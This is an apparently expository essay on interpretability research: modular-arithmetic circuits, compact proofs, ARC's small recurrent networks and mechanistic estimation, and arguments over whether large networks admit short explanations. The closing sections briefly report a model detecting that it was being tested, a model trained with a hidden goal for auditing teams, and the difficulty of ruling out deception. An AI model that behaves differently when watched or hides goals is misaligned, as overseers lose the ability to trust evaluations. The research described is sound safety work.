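Researchers can also miss a simple mechanism by looking for the wrong frequencies. Networks trained to multiply with remainders appeared to use every frequency, which suggested that their algorithm was harder to interpret. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they appeared this way because they were analyzed with a tool meant for addition. With remainders after division by 7, the powers of 3 run 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then repeat. We can multiply two numbers by adding their places in this list. Counting from zero, 2 is in place 2 and 6 is in place 3, so their product is in place 5, which holds the number 5. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer,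 since 12 leaves 5 when divided by 7. Once the numbers are in this order, the multiplication network also uses only a few frequencies.

It is less clear why training produces circles at all. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes each unit's frequency to its random starting weights. But *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) shows that a unit trained by itself doesn't always settle on one frequency. According to *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026), earlier work has not fully answered the question, partly because some of it assumes that frequencies are the right description.

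### Compact proofs

Evidence of this kind can also support rival explanations. McCracken and colleagues recount that one group explained how networks learn to combine shuffles of a few objects, and that another group then trained networks under identical conditions and reached a different explanation.

In 2024 Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues proposed testing an explanation more strictly by turning it into a proof that the network's accuracy is at least a certain figure. A good explanation should give a short proof and a high figure. They tried this on small transformers that find the largest of several numbers. With four numbers, each between 0 and 63, there are 16,777,216 possible sequences. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but the proof is very long and requires no understanding of how the network works.

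A shorter proof uses the networks' mechanism, which is to give more attention to larger numbers and copy the number that gets the most. To prove that a network is right whenever the largest number is 50, we only have to check the combination of the other three numbers that draws the most attention away from 50, rather than every combination. A proof that takes the numbers three at a time has 64³, or 262,144, cases to check.

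Gross and colleagues wrote 102 strategies for proving that a network reaches some minimum accuracy, and tried them on 151 networks trained from different random seeds. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the mechanism, and more accurate explanations gave better guarantees. But the accuracy that short proofs guaranteed was often much lower than the networks' actual accuracy.

The main reason was small errors with no pattern. An explanation typically replaces a table of weights with a simple pattern, and what is left over looks like noise. Suppose 100 leftovers, each 0.01 in size, affect the score of the right answer, which leads by 0.5. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel and typically add up to about 0.1, so the answer stays right. But a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they all lower the score, by a total of 1. Ruling that out means checking the leftovers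 in detail, which makes the proof long again. The allowances for the worst case also build up from one part of the network to the next.

Two follow-ups appeared later in 2024. Chun Hei Yip, Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and Gross studied a step in the pizza networks that earlier explanations had treated as a black box. They found that its units together estimate the area under a curve, each contributing one thin rectangle. Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi, Jacob Drori and Gross returned to the networks that combine shuffles. With their new explanation, they could guarantee at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks they trained, while the earlier explanations yielded no useful guarantee.

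### A network with ten weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) asks for an estimate instead of a proof. An estimate can assume that the leftovers are unrelated and so mostly cancel, unless someone gives a reason they don't. In January 2026 ARC released a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 weights as a challenge to anyone who wants to explain networks completely. ARC's *AlgZoo* gives the most detail on the networks trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For the list 3, 7, 4, the answer is the third position.

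These are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and use the same weights at every step. Each has a few hidden units, and each unit holds a value. When a new number arrives, each unit multiplies it by one weight, adds a weighted sum of all the units' previous values, and replaces a negative total with zero. After the last number, the network calculates a score for each position in the list from the hidden values. A network with d hidden units and lists of n numbers has d + d² + nd weights.

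The smallest network ARC discusses has two hidden units and reads two numbers, so it has 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 weights. With only two numbers, the second largest is just the smaller. After studying the trained network, ARC built a perfect version by hand that uses only the weights +1 and −1. At each step, its two units follow these rules:

- A becomes (new number) − A + B, or zero if that is negative.
- B becomes A − B − (new number), or zero if that is negative.

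Both units start at zero. If the numbers are 5 and then 2, A becomes 5 and B stays at 0. At the next step A would be 2 − 5 + 0 = −3, so it becomes 0, and B becomes 5 − 0 − 2 = 3. At the end, A is positive only if the first number is smaller, and B only if the second is. The network picks the first position if A is larger and the second if B is.

The trained network has the same pattern of signs, but the sizes of its weights are less tidy. If the two numbers are p and q, the difference between the network's two scores is always ap − bq, where a and b are positive and take different values in each of six regions of possible inputs. In four regions, knowing which of a and b is larger is enough to show that the answer is right. The other two contain the inputs where p and q are nearly equal, and there a and b match to about 1 part in 2,048. So the network is wrong only when p and q are extremely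 close. ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000 from this, very close to the measured rate. Finding such a low rate by testing would take tens of thousands of runs.

### Surprise accounting

ARC uses surprise accounting to judge whether an explanation is complete. A yes-or-no check that was equally likely to go either way counts as one bit of surprise, and a coincidence with a 1 in 2,048 chance counts as 11 bits. The total is the surprise in the explanation plus the surprise that remains about the network's accuracy given that explanation. With no explanation, a network that chose correctly between two options 1,000 times in a row would leave 1,000 bits of surprise.

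For the network with ten weights, the explanation leaves almost nothing surprising about its accuracy, so nearly all the cost comes from the explanation:

| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| The sign of each of the 10 weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the 4 weights between hidden units is greater than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which of a and b is larger in each of 4 regions | 4 |
| That a and b match to 1 part in 2,048 in 2 regions | 22 |
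| Total | 40 |

This resembles a two-part code, with the network's accuracy as the data. ARC says it fully understands a network when the total surprise is no greater than the amount of selection that produced the network. If one in 2^40 random settings of the weights would have worked as well, training did 40 bits of selection. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the selection in this case, since training probably had to make a and b nearly equal, but nobody measured the selection, so this is a judgement.

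Checking every region is practical only for tiny networks. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the length of the list, and the explanation would soon take more bits to write down than the weights themselves.

### From 32 weights to 432

The next network has four hidden units and 32 weights, takes three numbers as input, and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. ARC found approximate symmetries in it, so one check could often replace several. Estimating the network's accuracy this way was roughly as efficient as testing it. ARC thinks it "more-or-less" fully understands this network, but is less sure than with the smaller one. ARC again built a better version by hand, with 99.99 per cent accuracy.

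The network that ARC could not fully explain has 16 hidden units and 432 weights. It reads ten numbers, one at a time, and answers correctly in 95.3 per cent of cases. Each of the 16 units can be on or off at each of the ten steps, so there are up to 2^160 combinations, though many can't occur. ARC therefore looked for groups of units that do something recognisable.

Units 2 and 4 together keep track of the largest number so far. At each step, unit 2 takes the sum of their previous values, and unit 4 takes the amount by which the new number exceeds that sum. This is what happens with 3, 7 and 4:

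| New number | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 7 | 0 | 7 |

Units 1 and 6 use these values to calculate the largest number so far with one recent number left out, minus the newest number. This is useful because when the largest number is left out, the maximum of the rest is the second largest. Leaving 7 out of the list above gives a maximum of 4, while leaving out either of the others still gives 7.

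ARC extended the idea by building a network by hand that calculates all ten of these maximums and reaches 99 per cent accuracy. It has 22 hidden units and therefore, by the same formula, 726 weights. The trained network reaches 95.3 per cent with far fewer weights. ARC could not match most of the trained network's 16 units with units in the handmade one. ARC had used simple connections in five of the 16, but most of the other 11 connect strongly to many units at once. ARC also had no way to track its approximation errors, which grew as it moved on to more complicated units.

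ARC passed Lillicrap and Kording's test because the network it wrote by hand beats the trained one. ARC understands the task well, but the trained network does it differently.

Several readers posted partial explanations in response to the challenge. One found that four units closely follow a simple formula based on the largest number so far, the second largest, and how long ago the largest arrived. Another analysis found that setting every input to zero except the two largest raises accuracy to 100 per cent, so the network's mistakes come from interference by the other eight numbers. It also found that removing almost any unit greatly reduces accuracy. The hidden values move along a spiral as the network reads the list, and their position on the spiral records how long ago the important numbers arrived. A smaller shift shows whether the largest number came before or after the second largest.

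A reply asked for an estimate of the network's accuracy based on its weights rather than on observations of its units. The reader claimed to be getting close. After the network receives a large number, the set of active units stays fairly stable, so several steps can be combined into one simple calculation. Nobody in the discussion had yet used this to estimate the accuracy.

### The matching sampling principle

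ARC's challenge is to estimate the accuracy of the 432-weight network at least as efficiently as random testing does. This is hard because random testing takes so little computation. For a network that is right about 95 per cent of the time, testing on 45,000 random lists gives its accuracy to within about a tenth of a percentage point. That takes roughly 130 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second. ARC says that doing equally well by reasoning from the weights would be a major research breakthrough.

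It calls such an estimate mechanistic, because whoever makes it has to deduce the result from how the network works. Someone who tests a network on 100 inputs and gets the same answer each time will assume that there is a reason for this, and that it also applies to the inputs she hasn't tried. Someone making a mechanistic estimate can't assume this without identifying the reason.

Identifying a system's structure can greatly reduce the number of tests needed to estimate a rare risk. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a disaster that happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a one-in-a-million chance. It would take about 10^18 tests to see the disaster once, but someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate the chance of each separately, with about three million tests in all, and multiply the results.

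The Center's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that a mechanistic estimate can always do at least as well as random testing in the same computing time, if it has the right advice about the network's structure. The advice can't be much longer than the weights. It also has to help with a whole family of questions, because otherwise it could simply contain the answer to one. In this version, the advice only has to exist. In a stronger version, a program that monitors the training can also find the advice in about the time the training takes. Neither version requires the advice to be understandable to a person.

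The principle is not fully precise, because the Center has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Hilton (2025) says in *Low probability estimation* that the Center's researchers can classify most cases confidently but can't yet give a definition that others could check. Without one, critics can test particular methods but not the general conjecture.

Results on trained networks have not been encouraging so far. Hilton describes an experiment in estimating the probability of very unlikely outputs from small language models with one to four layers. The best method that used the network's internal values did better than plain sampling, but worse than methods that concentrated on testing inputs likely to produce the output.

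### Wide random networks

The Center then went back to untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) take a plain layered network with random weights and estimate its average output over inputs drawn from a bell curve. The estimate is for one particular network whose weights they can read, not for random networks in general.

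A single unit shows why this can work without running the network. Suppose the unit's total follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the unit replaces negative totals with zero. Its average output is then 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating that average from 10,000 random trials instead would typically give an error of about 0.006.

In a wide layer, each total is a sum of many small contributions, so its distribution is nearly a bell curve. The method of Wu and colleagues calculates the average value of each unit in one layer and how the units vary together, then uses these to calculate the same quantities for the next layer. It also tracks corrections, called cumulants, for how far the values depart from a bell curve. Tracking more cumulants makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computing.

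For layers n units wide, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a typical error of ε. The best new method takes time proportional to n/ε² if the number of layers is fixed and ε is small enough. In experiments with 256 units per layer, it outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, it began to do worse than sampling when it tracked the most complicated corrections. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the method is often slower in practice because nobody has seriously tried to make it run fast.

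The method does especially well with rare events. It estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with an error of less than 30 per cent, using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 test runs, which would probably not produce even one such event.

The method fails on trained networks because it relies on the weights being random. Random weights keep departures from a bell curve small and make the complicated ones less important. Training can make a few complicated departures matter a great deal, and the method provides no way to identify them. ARC hopes to supply this information as advice, updated after every training step. It compares the result for random networks to the first step of a proof by induction, and expects the next step to be much harder.

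The result doesn't help with the 432-weight network either. That network is trained, is only 16 units wide, and uses the same weights at every step. The Center expects reusing weights in this way to make even random networks much harder to analyse.

### Explanations for machines

If the Alignment Research Center (ARC) succeeds, a person could feed its advice to a program and get back a number, such as the chance that the network fails on a certain kind of input. She probably couldn't read the advice herself. Hilton concedes that "explanation" may be a poor word for this, and ARC says its approach is perhaps not "interpretability".

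Such advice would save computing time, but it needn't be short, so it wouldn't have to be a compressed theory. It would be more useful than AlphaZero's training recipe, which is short but too slow to use for answering questions. It would also do more than a perfect simulation of a chip, which shows what happens in one case at a time.

Whether this counts as understanding depends on who is supposed to understand. The program might meet Freeborn's definition, since it would make predictions from real regularities in the network. The person running it would be more like Wilkenfeld's user who knows only which button to press. She could still learn a lot by querying the program many times and looking for patterns in its output, but she would have to work out the theory herself.

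The Center's tests can look too strict. A doctor can understand the heart very well and still count a patient's pulse, because counting is quicker and more accurate than working it out from anatomy. Similarly, the readers who found the spiral in the 432-weight network learned something real about it, even though random testing measures its accuracy better. Full understanding in the Center's sense is even more demanding, since it has to account for all the accuracy that training produced, including any part that comes from accidents of one training run, which a good theory arguably doesn't have to explain.

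But weaker tests have let mistakes through, as the history of the clock shows. Strictness also matters more when people care about rare failures. An explanation that covers 95 per cent of a network's behaviour may leave out exactly the cases that worry an engineer, whereas the full account of the ten-weight network predicts how often the network fails and on which inputs. Hilton says the Center shifted from bits of surprise to estimates because it was hard to say why an explanation needed to meet the earlier standard. A good estimate of a rare failure is useful even if it doesn't count as understanding.

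ARC argues that people will probably need to be able to explain networks with a few hundred weights easily before they can fully explain language models with billions. That may be true of full explanations, but the number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to explain in outline. The addition network has about 500 times as many weights as the one ARC could not fully explain, yet far more of its behaviour can be explained in a page. Addition with remainders has an exact mathematical structure, and the network had many more units than it needed. The smaller network had to do a messier task with 16 units, nearly all of which mattered.

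## Whether large trained networks have a short explanation

Mathematicians had a short theory of addition with remainders long before anyone trained a network to do it. Nobody has a comparable theory of English or of what a pedestrian looks like, and the networks that process English or recognize pedestrians have millions or billions of weights. Some researchers think such a network can't have a short explanation, or that a short one would be of little use.

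### The argument from incompressibility

Lillicrap and Kording gave one version of the argument in 2019. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott gave another in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They quote a 2018 interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said of recognising pedestrians that if simple rules could do it, "it would have been a solved problem ages ago". Put together, the argument runs like this:

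1. A large network performs well because its weights hold a great deal of information about the world.
2. Most of that information can't be compressed, because it consists of particulars that don't follow from anything else.
3. If a short explanation captured what the network does, a small program or a small network would do the job as well.
4. No small system does the job as well.
5. So any explanation short enough for a person to grasp leaves out part of what the network does.
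6. What it leaves out is mostly the rare cases, which matter most for safety.

Lillicrap and Kording use the balloon as an example of a particular. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song mentions red ones. Nobody could work out these facts from general principles, and people know similar things about roughly 30,000 categories of object.

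Hendrycks and Hiscott compare the weights of an advanced model, which fill terabytes, with an explanation that fits in a person's short-term memory, which is about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte. Requiring an explanation to be that short is a very demanding standard. The textbook account of the 6502 processor is longer than a paragraph, and no biologist keeps all of biology in mind at once. A theory too long for one person to hold in mind could still exist, and a team could divide it up.

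### How much a network can store

Several groups have measured how much information a weight can hold. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained language models on the biographies of invented people. Because they chose each detail at random, they knew exactly how many bits a biography contained. A birth date was one of 67,200 possibilities, which takes 16 bits. Birth city, university, subject and employer together took about 30 more. The city where each person worked added almost nothing, because it was always the city of the employer's headquarters.

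After a model had seen each fact about 1,000 times, it could store about 2 bits per weight, whatever its size or shape. A model with 7 billion weights could therefore hold

7 billion × 2 bits = 14 billion bits, or 1.75 gigabytes.

The weights take 112 billion bits at 16 bits each, so the facts would account for an eighth of the file. Rounding every weight to 8 bits lost none of the facts, but rounding to 4 bits cut the capacity to 0.7 bits per weight. Facts that the model had seen only 100 times took up twice as much room. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that 14 billion bits is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks, based on a guess that those 20.5 billion words contain less than 0.7 bits of knowledge each.

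Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random strings instead of biographies, so that the models had nothing to learn except the strings. Suppose each token is one of 2,048, which takes 11 bits to specify. If the trained model gives the right token a probability of 1 in 8, specifying that token takes only 3 more bits, so the model has memorised the other 8. Morris and colleagues added up the memorised bits over whole datasets and made the datasets larger until the total stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the capacity only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per weight.

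These figures depend a good deal on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per weight for small transformers memorising random labels. All three experiments used incompressible data. They show that a large network can store an enormous number of particulars, but not how much of a real network's weights is used to store them.

A real language model cannot store all the text it is trained on. At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights could hold about 29 billion bits. If it trains on 15 trillion tokens, it has about one bit for every 520 tokens. Morris and colleagues found that on ordinary text, models memorise particular passages until they reach capacity. With more text than that, they memorise less and rely more on patterns that many passages share. Limited capacity therefore pushes a network towards compressing its data, although the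 patterns it finds may still be very numerous.

### Facts and the mechanism that uses them

The entries in a dictionary program may fill hundreds of megabytes, and nobody can shorten them much. But a programmer can explain in a paragraph how the program finds a word and displays its entry. That paragraph is a compressed theory of how the program works, even though it doesn't include the meaning of "balloon". In a two-part code, the paragraph would be the short model, and the entries would be the long list of corrections after it.

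Lillicrap and Kording are probably right that no short account could do what a large network does, because it would lack the entries. There could still be a short account of how the network uses them.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) offers some evidence that models have come to need fewer weights for skills but not for facts. On common tests of ability, a model with 7 billion weights in 2026 can match one with 70 billion from 2023. To test factual knowledge, Li wrote 1,400 questions, such as the year in which an obscure institution opened, and tried to exclude any that a model could answer by reasoning. Among 93 models of known size, scores rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of weights. If facts had become more compact as quickly as skills, scores for models of the same size should have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month, but the measured rise was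 0.13 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

The test somewhat favours larger models, because Li dropped questions that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong. Also, a skill that fits into fewer weights isn't necessarily easier to explain.

Researchers have also tried to find individual facts inside networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, describes a method called ROME. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". A researcher records the activity in each layer, then adds noise to the input so that the model no longer outputs "Paris". She restores the recorded activity one layer at a time to see which layer does most to bring "Paris" back. Then she makes a small change to that layer's weights so that the model outputs "Rome" instead.

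Early versions of this method damaged unrelated abilities, but later ones cause much less damage. That suggests people can separate facts from the rest of the network to some degree. But in 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues found that the layer identified by tracing is often not the best one to edit, so a successful edit doesn't prove that the fact was stored there.

Much of what a language model has learned is also hard to class as either fact or mechanism. English speakers say "strong tea" but "a powerful engine", and learners have no general principle for choosing the adjective. If a model's skill with language consists largely of such habits, a full account of that skill would be long too.

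### Whether a small network could do the same job

Distillation is one way to shrink a trained network. A small network learns to copy the large one's probabilities, instead of learning only from the correct answers. In 2015 Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean tried it on handwritten digits. Their large network made 67 errors on 10,000 test images. A smaller one made 146 when it learned only from the correct answers and 74 when it learned from the large network.

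So the small network could represent nearly all of the skill but couldn't learn it from the correct answers alone. Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest that if a model had a very short explanation, people might not have needed such a complex system. But learning a task may require a large network even if a smaller one can perform it afterwards.

Another method, pruning, removes weights. In 2023 Elias Frantar and Dan Alistarh removed half of the 175 billion weights in a language model with little loss of accuracy. Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin had earlier found that some image networks contain a smaller network, with 10 to 20 per cent of the weights, that can learn the task just as well by itself if it starts from the same initial values.

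These savings are far too small to reduce terabytes to something a person could read. Removing nine weights out of ten from a one-terabyte file still leaves 100 gigabytes. Converting a network into a readable form can also make it less accurate. In 2017 Nicholas Frosst and Hinton turned a digit-recognising network into a decision tree, which classifies an image through a series of simple tests. The network was right about 99.2 per cent of the time and the tree 96.8 per cent, so the tree made about four times as many errors. A tree trained directly on the images did worse still, at 94.5 per cent.

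Some evidence suggests that networks tend to learn simple functions when the data allow it. In 2018 Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis gave small networks random weights and recorded what they computed. Each network took seven yes-or-no inputs, so it computed one of 2^128 possible tables of answers. Some simple tables came up again and again, and complicated ones were far rarer. If all the tables were equally likely, none should have appeared twice. Training therefore starts from a strong bias towards simple functions.

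The bias towards simplicity is only a tendency, since the random-string experiments show that networks can memorise patternless data when trained on it. The bias also concerns the table of answers a network gives, and a network can produce a simple table by a complicated route.

The claim that a short explanation would give us an equally good small system is the weakest step in the argument. Natural selection explains why giraffes have long necks, but knowing this isn't enough to build one. Similarly, a short explanation could help us answer many questions about a network without being able to replace it.

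Hinton's remark is more persuasive, because able engineers spent decades looking for rules to recognise pedestrians. Their failure is decent evidence that no short rule about pixels would work. It is weaker evidence against short rules that use the network's own intermediate results, which might include something like "a leg in mid-stride", because those engineers didn't have such results to work with.

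### The comparison with expert systems

Quan Cheng of Tsinghua University tries to turn Hinton's point into a proof in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*. Cheng compares language models with expert systems, programs popular in the 1980s that apply "if–then" rules. Engineers usually wrote the rules after interviewing experts such as doctors.

Cheng argues that the valuable capabilities of language models are exactly the ones that no readable rules can capture. Cheng defines a full explanation of a model as a set of readable rules that describes its behaviour on every input. Such a set would be equivalent to an expert system, but expert systems have been much weaker than language models, so readable rules can't cover everything a language model does.

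The argument uses "expert system" in two senses. A full set of rules for a language model would be an expert system in the sense that it consists of rules, but the expert systems that proved weak were ones that people had written. Someone in 1990 could have argued in the same way that no neural network would ever write a good essay, because no network so far had come close.

The old expert systems were also tiny. MYCIN, a medical system from the 1970s, had about 600 rules. At 200 bits each, they would take up 120,000 bits, less than a hundred-thousandth of the 14 billion that a medium-sized language model can store. Engineers could also include only what experts could put into words. The failure of these systems is good evidence that experts can't state everything they know, as the philosopher Michael Polanyi had already argued, but it doesn't show much about rules that someone might extract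 from a trained network.

The weights of a language model, together with the instructions for using them, are a complete set of rules for it. Anyone who can multiply and add could follow these rules, but at one multiplication every ten seconds, producing a single token with a 7-billion-weight model would take more than 2,000 years. Whether a language model also has a readable set of rules depends on what counts as readable and on how much shorter the rules could get.

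Cheng has another reason for thinking they can't get much shorter. Human language and logic are made of separate symbols, whereas skills such as a butcher's knife work depend on many continuous quantities that affect one another. No geometric term exactly describes the shape of a watermelon, for example. But a file of measurements can describe a watermelon to a tenth of a millimetre, and computers store a network's weights as separate symbols too. Cheng also argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that a model can't explain itself. The theorem says that certain formal systems can't prove every truth about arithmetic, but a system can still contain an accurate description of itself, just as some short programs can print their own code.

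Even if the proof worked, it would show only that readable rules can't capture some capabilities, not that they can't capture anything valuable. Cheng accepts that partial explanations are worth having, especially of the most dangerous blind spots. The more modest claim that a complete and readable set of rules would be extremely long is quite plausible, but it needs evidence from networks, which the history of expert systems doesn't provide.

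### Sparse autoencoders

A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. A likely reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units. For example, two units can represent three features as the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only one feature is present at a time, the two values together identify it. But the first unit's value is hard to interpret by itself, because all three features affect it.

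A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this. It is a separate small network that takes the values x of all the units in a layer and calculates a much longer list of feature strengths f, nearly all of them zero. It then rebuilds x by adding up a direction d for each feature in proportion to its strength. Training makes this total as small as possible:

|x − Σ fᵢdᵢ|² + λ Σ fᵢ

The squared difference penalises inaccurate copies, and the λ term penalises using many features at once. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. In 2024 Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from its model Claude 3 Sonnet. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers forced it to a high value, the model mentioned the bridge in almost every answer.

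This shows that the activity inside a large model contains a lot that people can recognise, but it doesn't provide a short theory of the model. At ten words a label, a list of 34 million features would fill about 3,400 books and still leave out how the features interact.

In March 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind announced that they were giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They had used the autoencoders' features to detect harmful intent in people's messages, and found that a linear probe, a simple baseline that takes a weighted sum of a layer's raw values, did better. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite this as part of a long record of disappointment. But the probe worked, so the result is odd evidence that networks are inscrutable. If one weighted sum shows whether a message is harmful, then that question has a fairly short answer inside the network, and the autoencoder was an inefficient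 way to find it.

### Circuit tracing

*Circuit Tracing* (Anthropic, 2025) presents a method for explaining how features interact. Researchers train a "replacement model", in which more readable components imitate parts of the original. For a given prompt, they then graph which features contributed to which others and to the output.

In one prompt, the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed that features for Texas came between "Dallas" and the answer, "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Willison's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reports that they also found similar circuits when they gave the model a single prompt in three languages. This is encouraging for a short theory, because a mechanism shared by three languages needs only one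 explanation.

The researchers said that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published were successes. The main gap was that the original graphs didn't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another, which was the most important step for many prompts. Later work has started to fill this gap.

The replacement model may also get the right output in a different way from the original. Barez and colleagues point out that if researchers find no sign of deception in a replacement model, they can't conclude that the original has none.

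### Networks trained to be readable

Another approach is to train a network that is easier to read from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with small models trained on Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each part of the network to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each unit had just a few connections.

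They gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a piece of text in a program should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as many units as they could while keeping the model just good enough at the task. They removed each unit by fixing it at its average value. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability.

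The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. One unit detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention step finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text, where the model uses it to choose the closing mark. When the researchers removed only the units in the circuit, the model performed the task poorly, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the remaining weights in weight-sparse models can be explained one at a time, which isn't true of ordinary models.

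The sparse models that Gao and colleagues train need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability. The researchers haven't managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they don't expect models of this kind to ever match the best ordinary ones. They are trying to link sparse models to ordinary ones, so that people can use the sparse model to interpret the ordinary one, but the results are preliminary.

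The models also illustrate how a description can become easier to read without becoming shorter. Gao and colleagues found that a larger model with the same number of nonzero weights is both more capable and easier to interpret, but the positions of those weights take more bits to specify. Locating 10 million nonzero weights takes about 81 million bits if there are 1 billion weights in total, and about 114 million if there are 10 billion. The Sheffer stroke was the opposite case, in which a shorter theory was harder to follow.

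Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple, and interpreted them by hand. They expect the circuits for complicated behaviour in more capable models to be extremely large, and admit that such models may work in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

### Rare cases

Hendrycks and Hiscott's worry about rare cases doesn't depend on any claim about incompressibility. They quote the psychologist Bob Rehder, who wrote that people looking for explanations tend to search for general patterns and may overlook exceptions.

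Some explanations of large models have proved less accurate when the inputs changed slightly. In 2023 DeepMind researchers studied how Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, answers multiple-choice questions, and found a group of components that seemed to be responsible. When they changed the format of the questions slightly, those components accounted for less of the model's performance.

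But a short explanation can also help people find rare cases. One of the circuits that Gao and colleagues interpreted determines whether a list in a Python program needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and outputs two closing brackets if the average is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.07. A simple list with one opening bracket in 20 tokens averages 0.05, and a list inside another list, with two in 20, averages 0.1, so the model gets both right. But if the nested list is 40 tokens long, the average falls to 0.05, and we would expect the model to close only one bracket by mistake. We would expect the opposite mistake if a comment before a simple list contained an extra opening bracket.

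The researchers tested both predictions, and the model made both mistakes. Lengthening the list also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. A tester who didn't know about the averaging might have taken a long time to find these failures.

So a short explanation can still cover the rare cases. It is more likely to do so if it describes the mechanism rather than just typical behaviour, because the mechanism also determines what happens on unusual inputs. But closing brackets is a very simple task, and nobody has yet predicted the rare failures of a leading language model from a description of its mechanism.

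### Top-down and bottom-up research

Most of this work is bottom-up, since it tries to build up an account of the whole from weights, units or small features. Hendrycks and Hiscott think researchers should work top-down, as meteorologists do when they study pressure and temperature instead of following every molecule. They prefer representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many units at once. For example, a researcher can run a model on pairs of honest and dishonest statements and calculate the average difference in its activity, which gives a direction for honesty. She can then measure how far the model's activity points in that direction, or add some of that direction to the activity as the model writes to make its answers more honest.

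The method is quick and works on large models. Hendrycks and Hiscott note that removing entire layers often leaves a model's behaviour much the same, which suggests that the organisation of the whole matters more than any single part. Lillicrap and Kording give a reason to doubt the comparison with physics. A few variables can describe a gas because its atoms are all alike and quickly lose the effects of their past, whereas each cell in a brain may be different and carry traces of a lifetime. The same may be true of the units in a trained network. Directions that researchers find with one set of examples often work less well on related tasks, and they can fail without any sign.

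A researcher also has to know what she is looking for before she can collect pairs of examples. Bottom-up work can turn up mechanisms nobody had thought of, such as averaging brackets over the whole text, but it is much slower and more expensive. According to Barez and colleagues, training the components for circuit tracing can take thousands of hours on graphics processors for a model with 9 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Bottom-up work also tends to produce many separate pieces, and no one knows how to combine them into an account of a whole model.

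### Ambitious and pragmatic research

Researchers also disagree about how much understanding to aim for. Leo Gao, who led the work on sparse models, argues for what he calls ambitious interpretability, the pursuit of a complete account of how a model works. Its supporters say that a partial account can't rule out a hidden failure. If researchers have examined 30 per cent of a model's computation and found nothing deceptive, any deception could be in the other 70 per cent. Supporters accept that current methods fall far short of a complete account, and propose to start with loose tests of an explanation and make them stricter as methods improve.

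Neel Nanda, who led the study of addition on a circle, now argues for a pragmatic approach. He and his colleagues choose tasks that they can test on today's models and that should help make future ones safe, and they use whatever method works best, even if it doesn't involve looking inside the model. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model often detected that it was being tested, which made the results hard to trust. Researchers found a direction in its activity related to this awareness and suppressed it to see how the model behaved without it, and they could do this without knowing how the model recognised a test. In another study, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it, which let them compare the teams' methods.

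The ambitious programme depends on large networks having a complete explanation that people can eventually find and use, possibly with the help of other AI systems. The pragmatic programme can succeed even if no such explanation exists, but it will probably never show that a model has no hidden faults.

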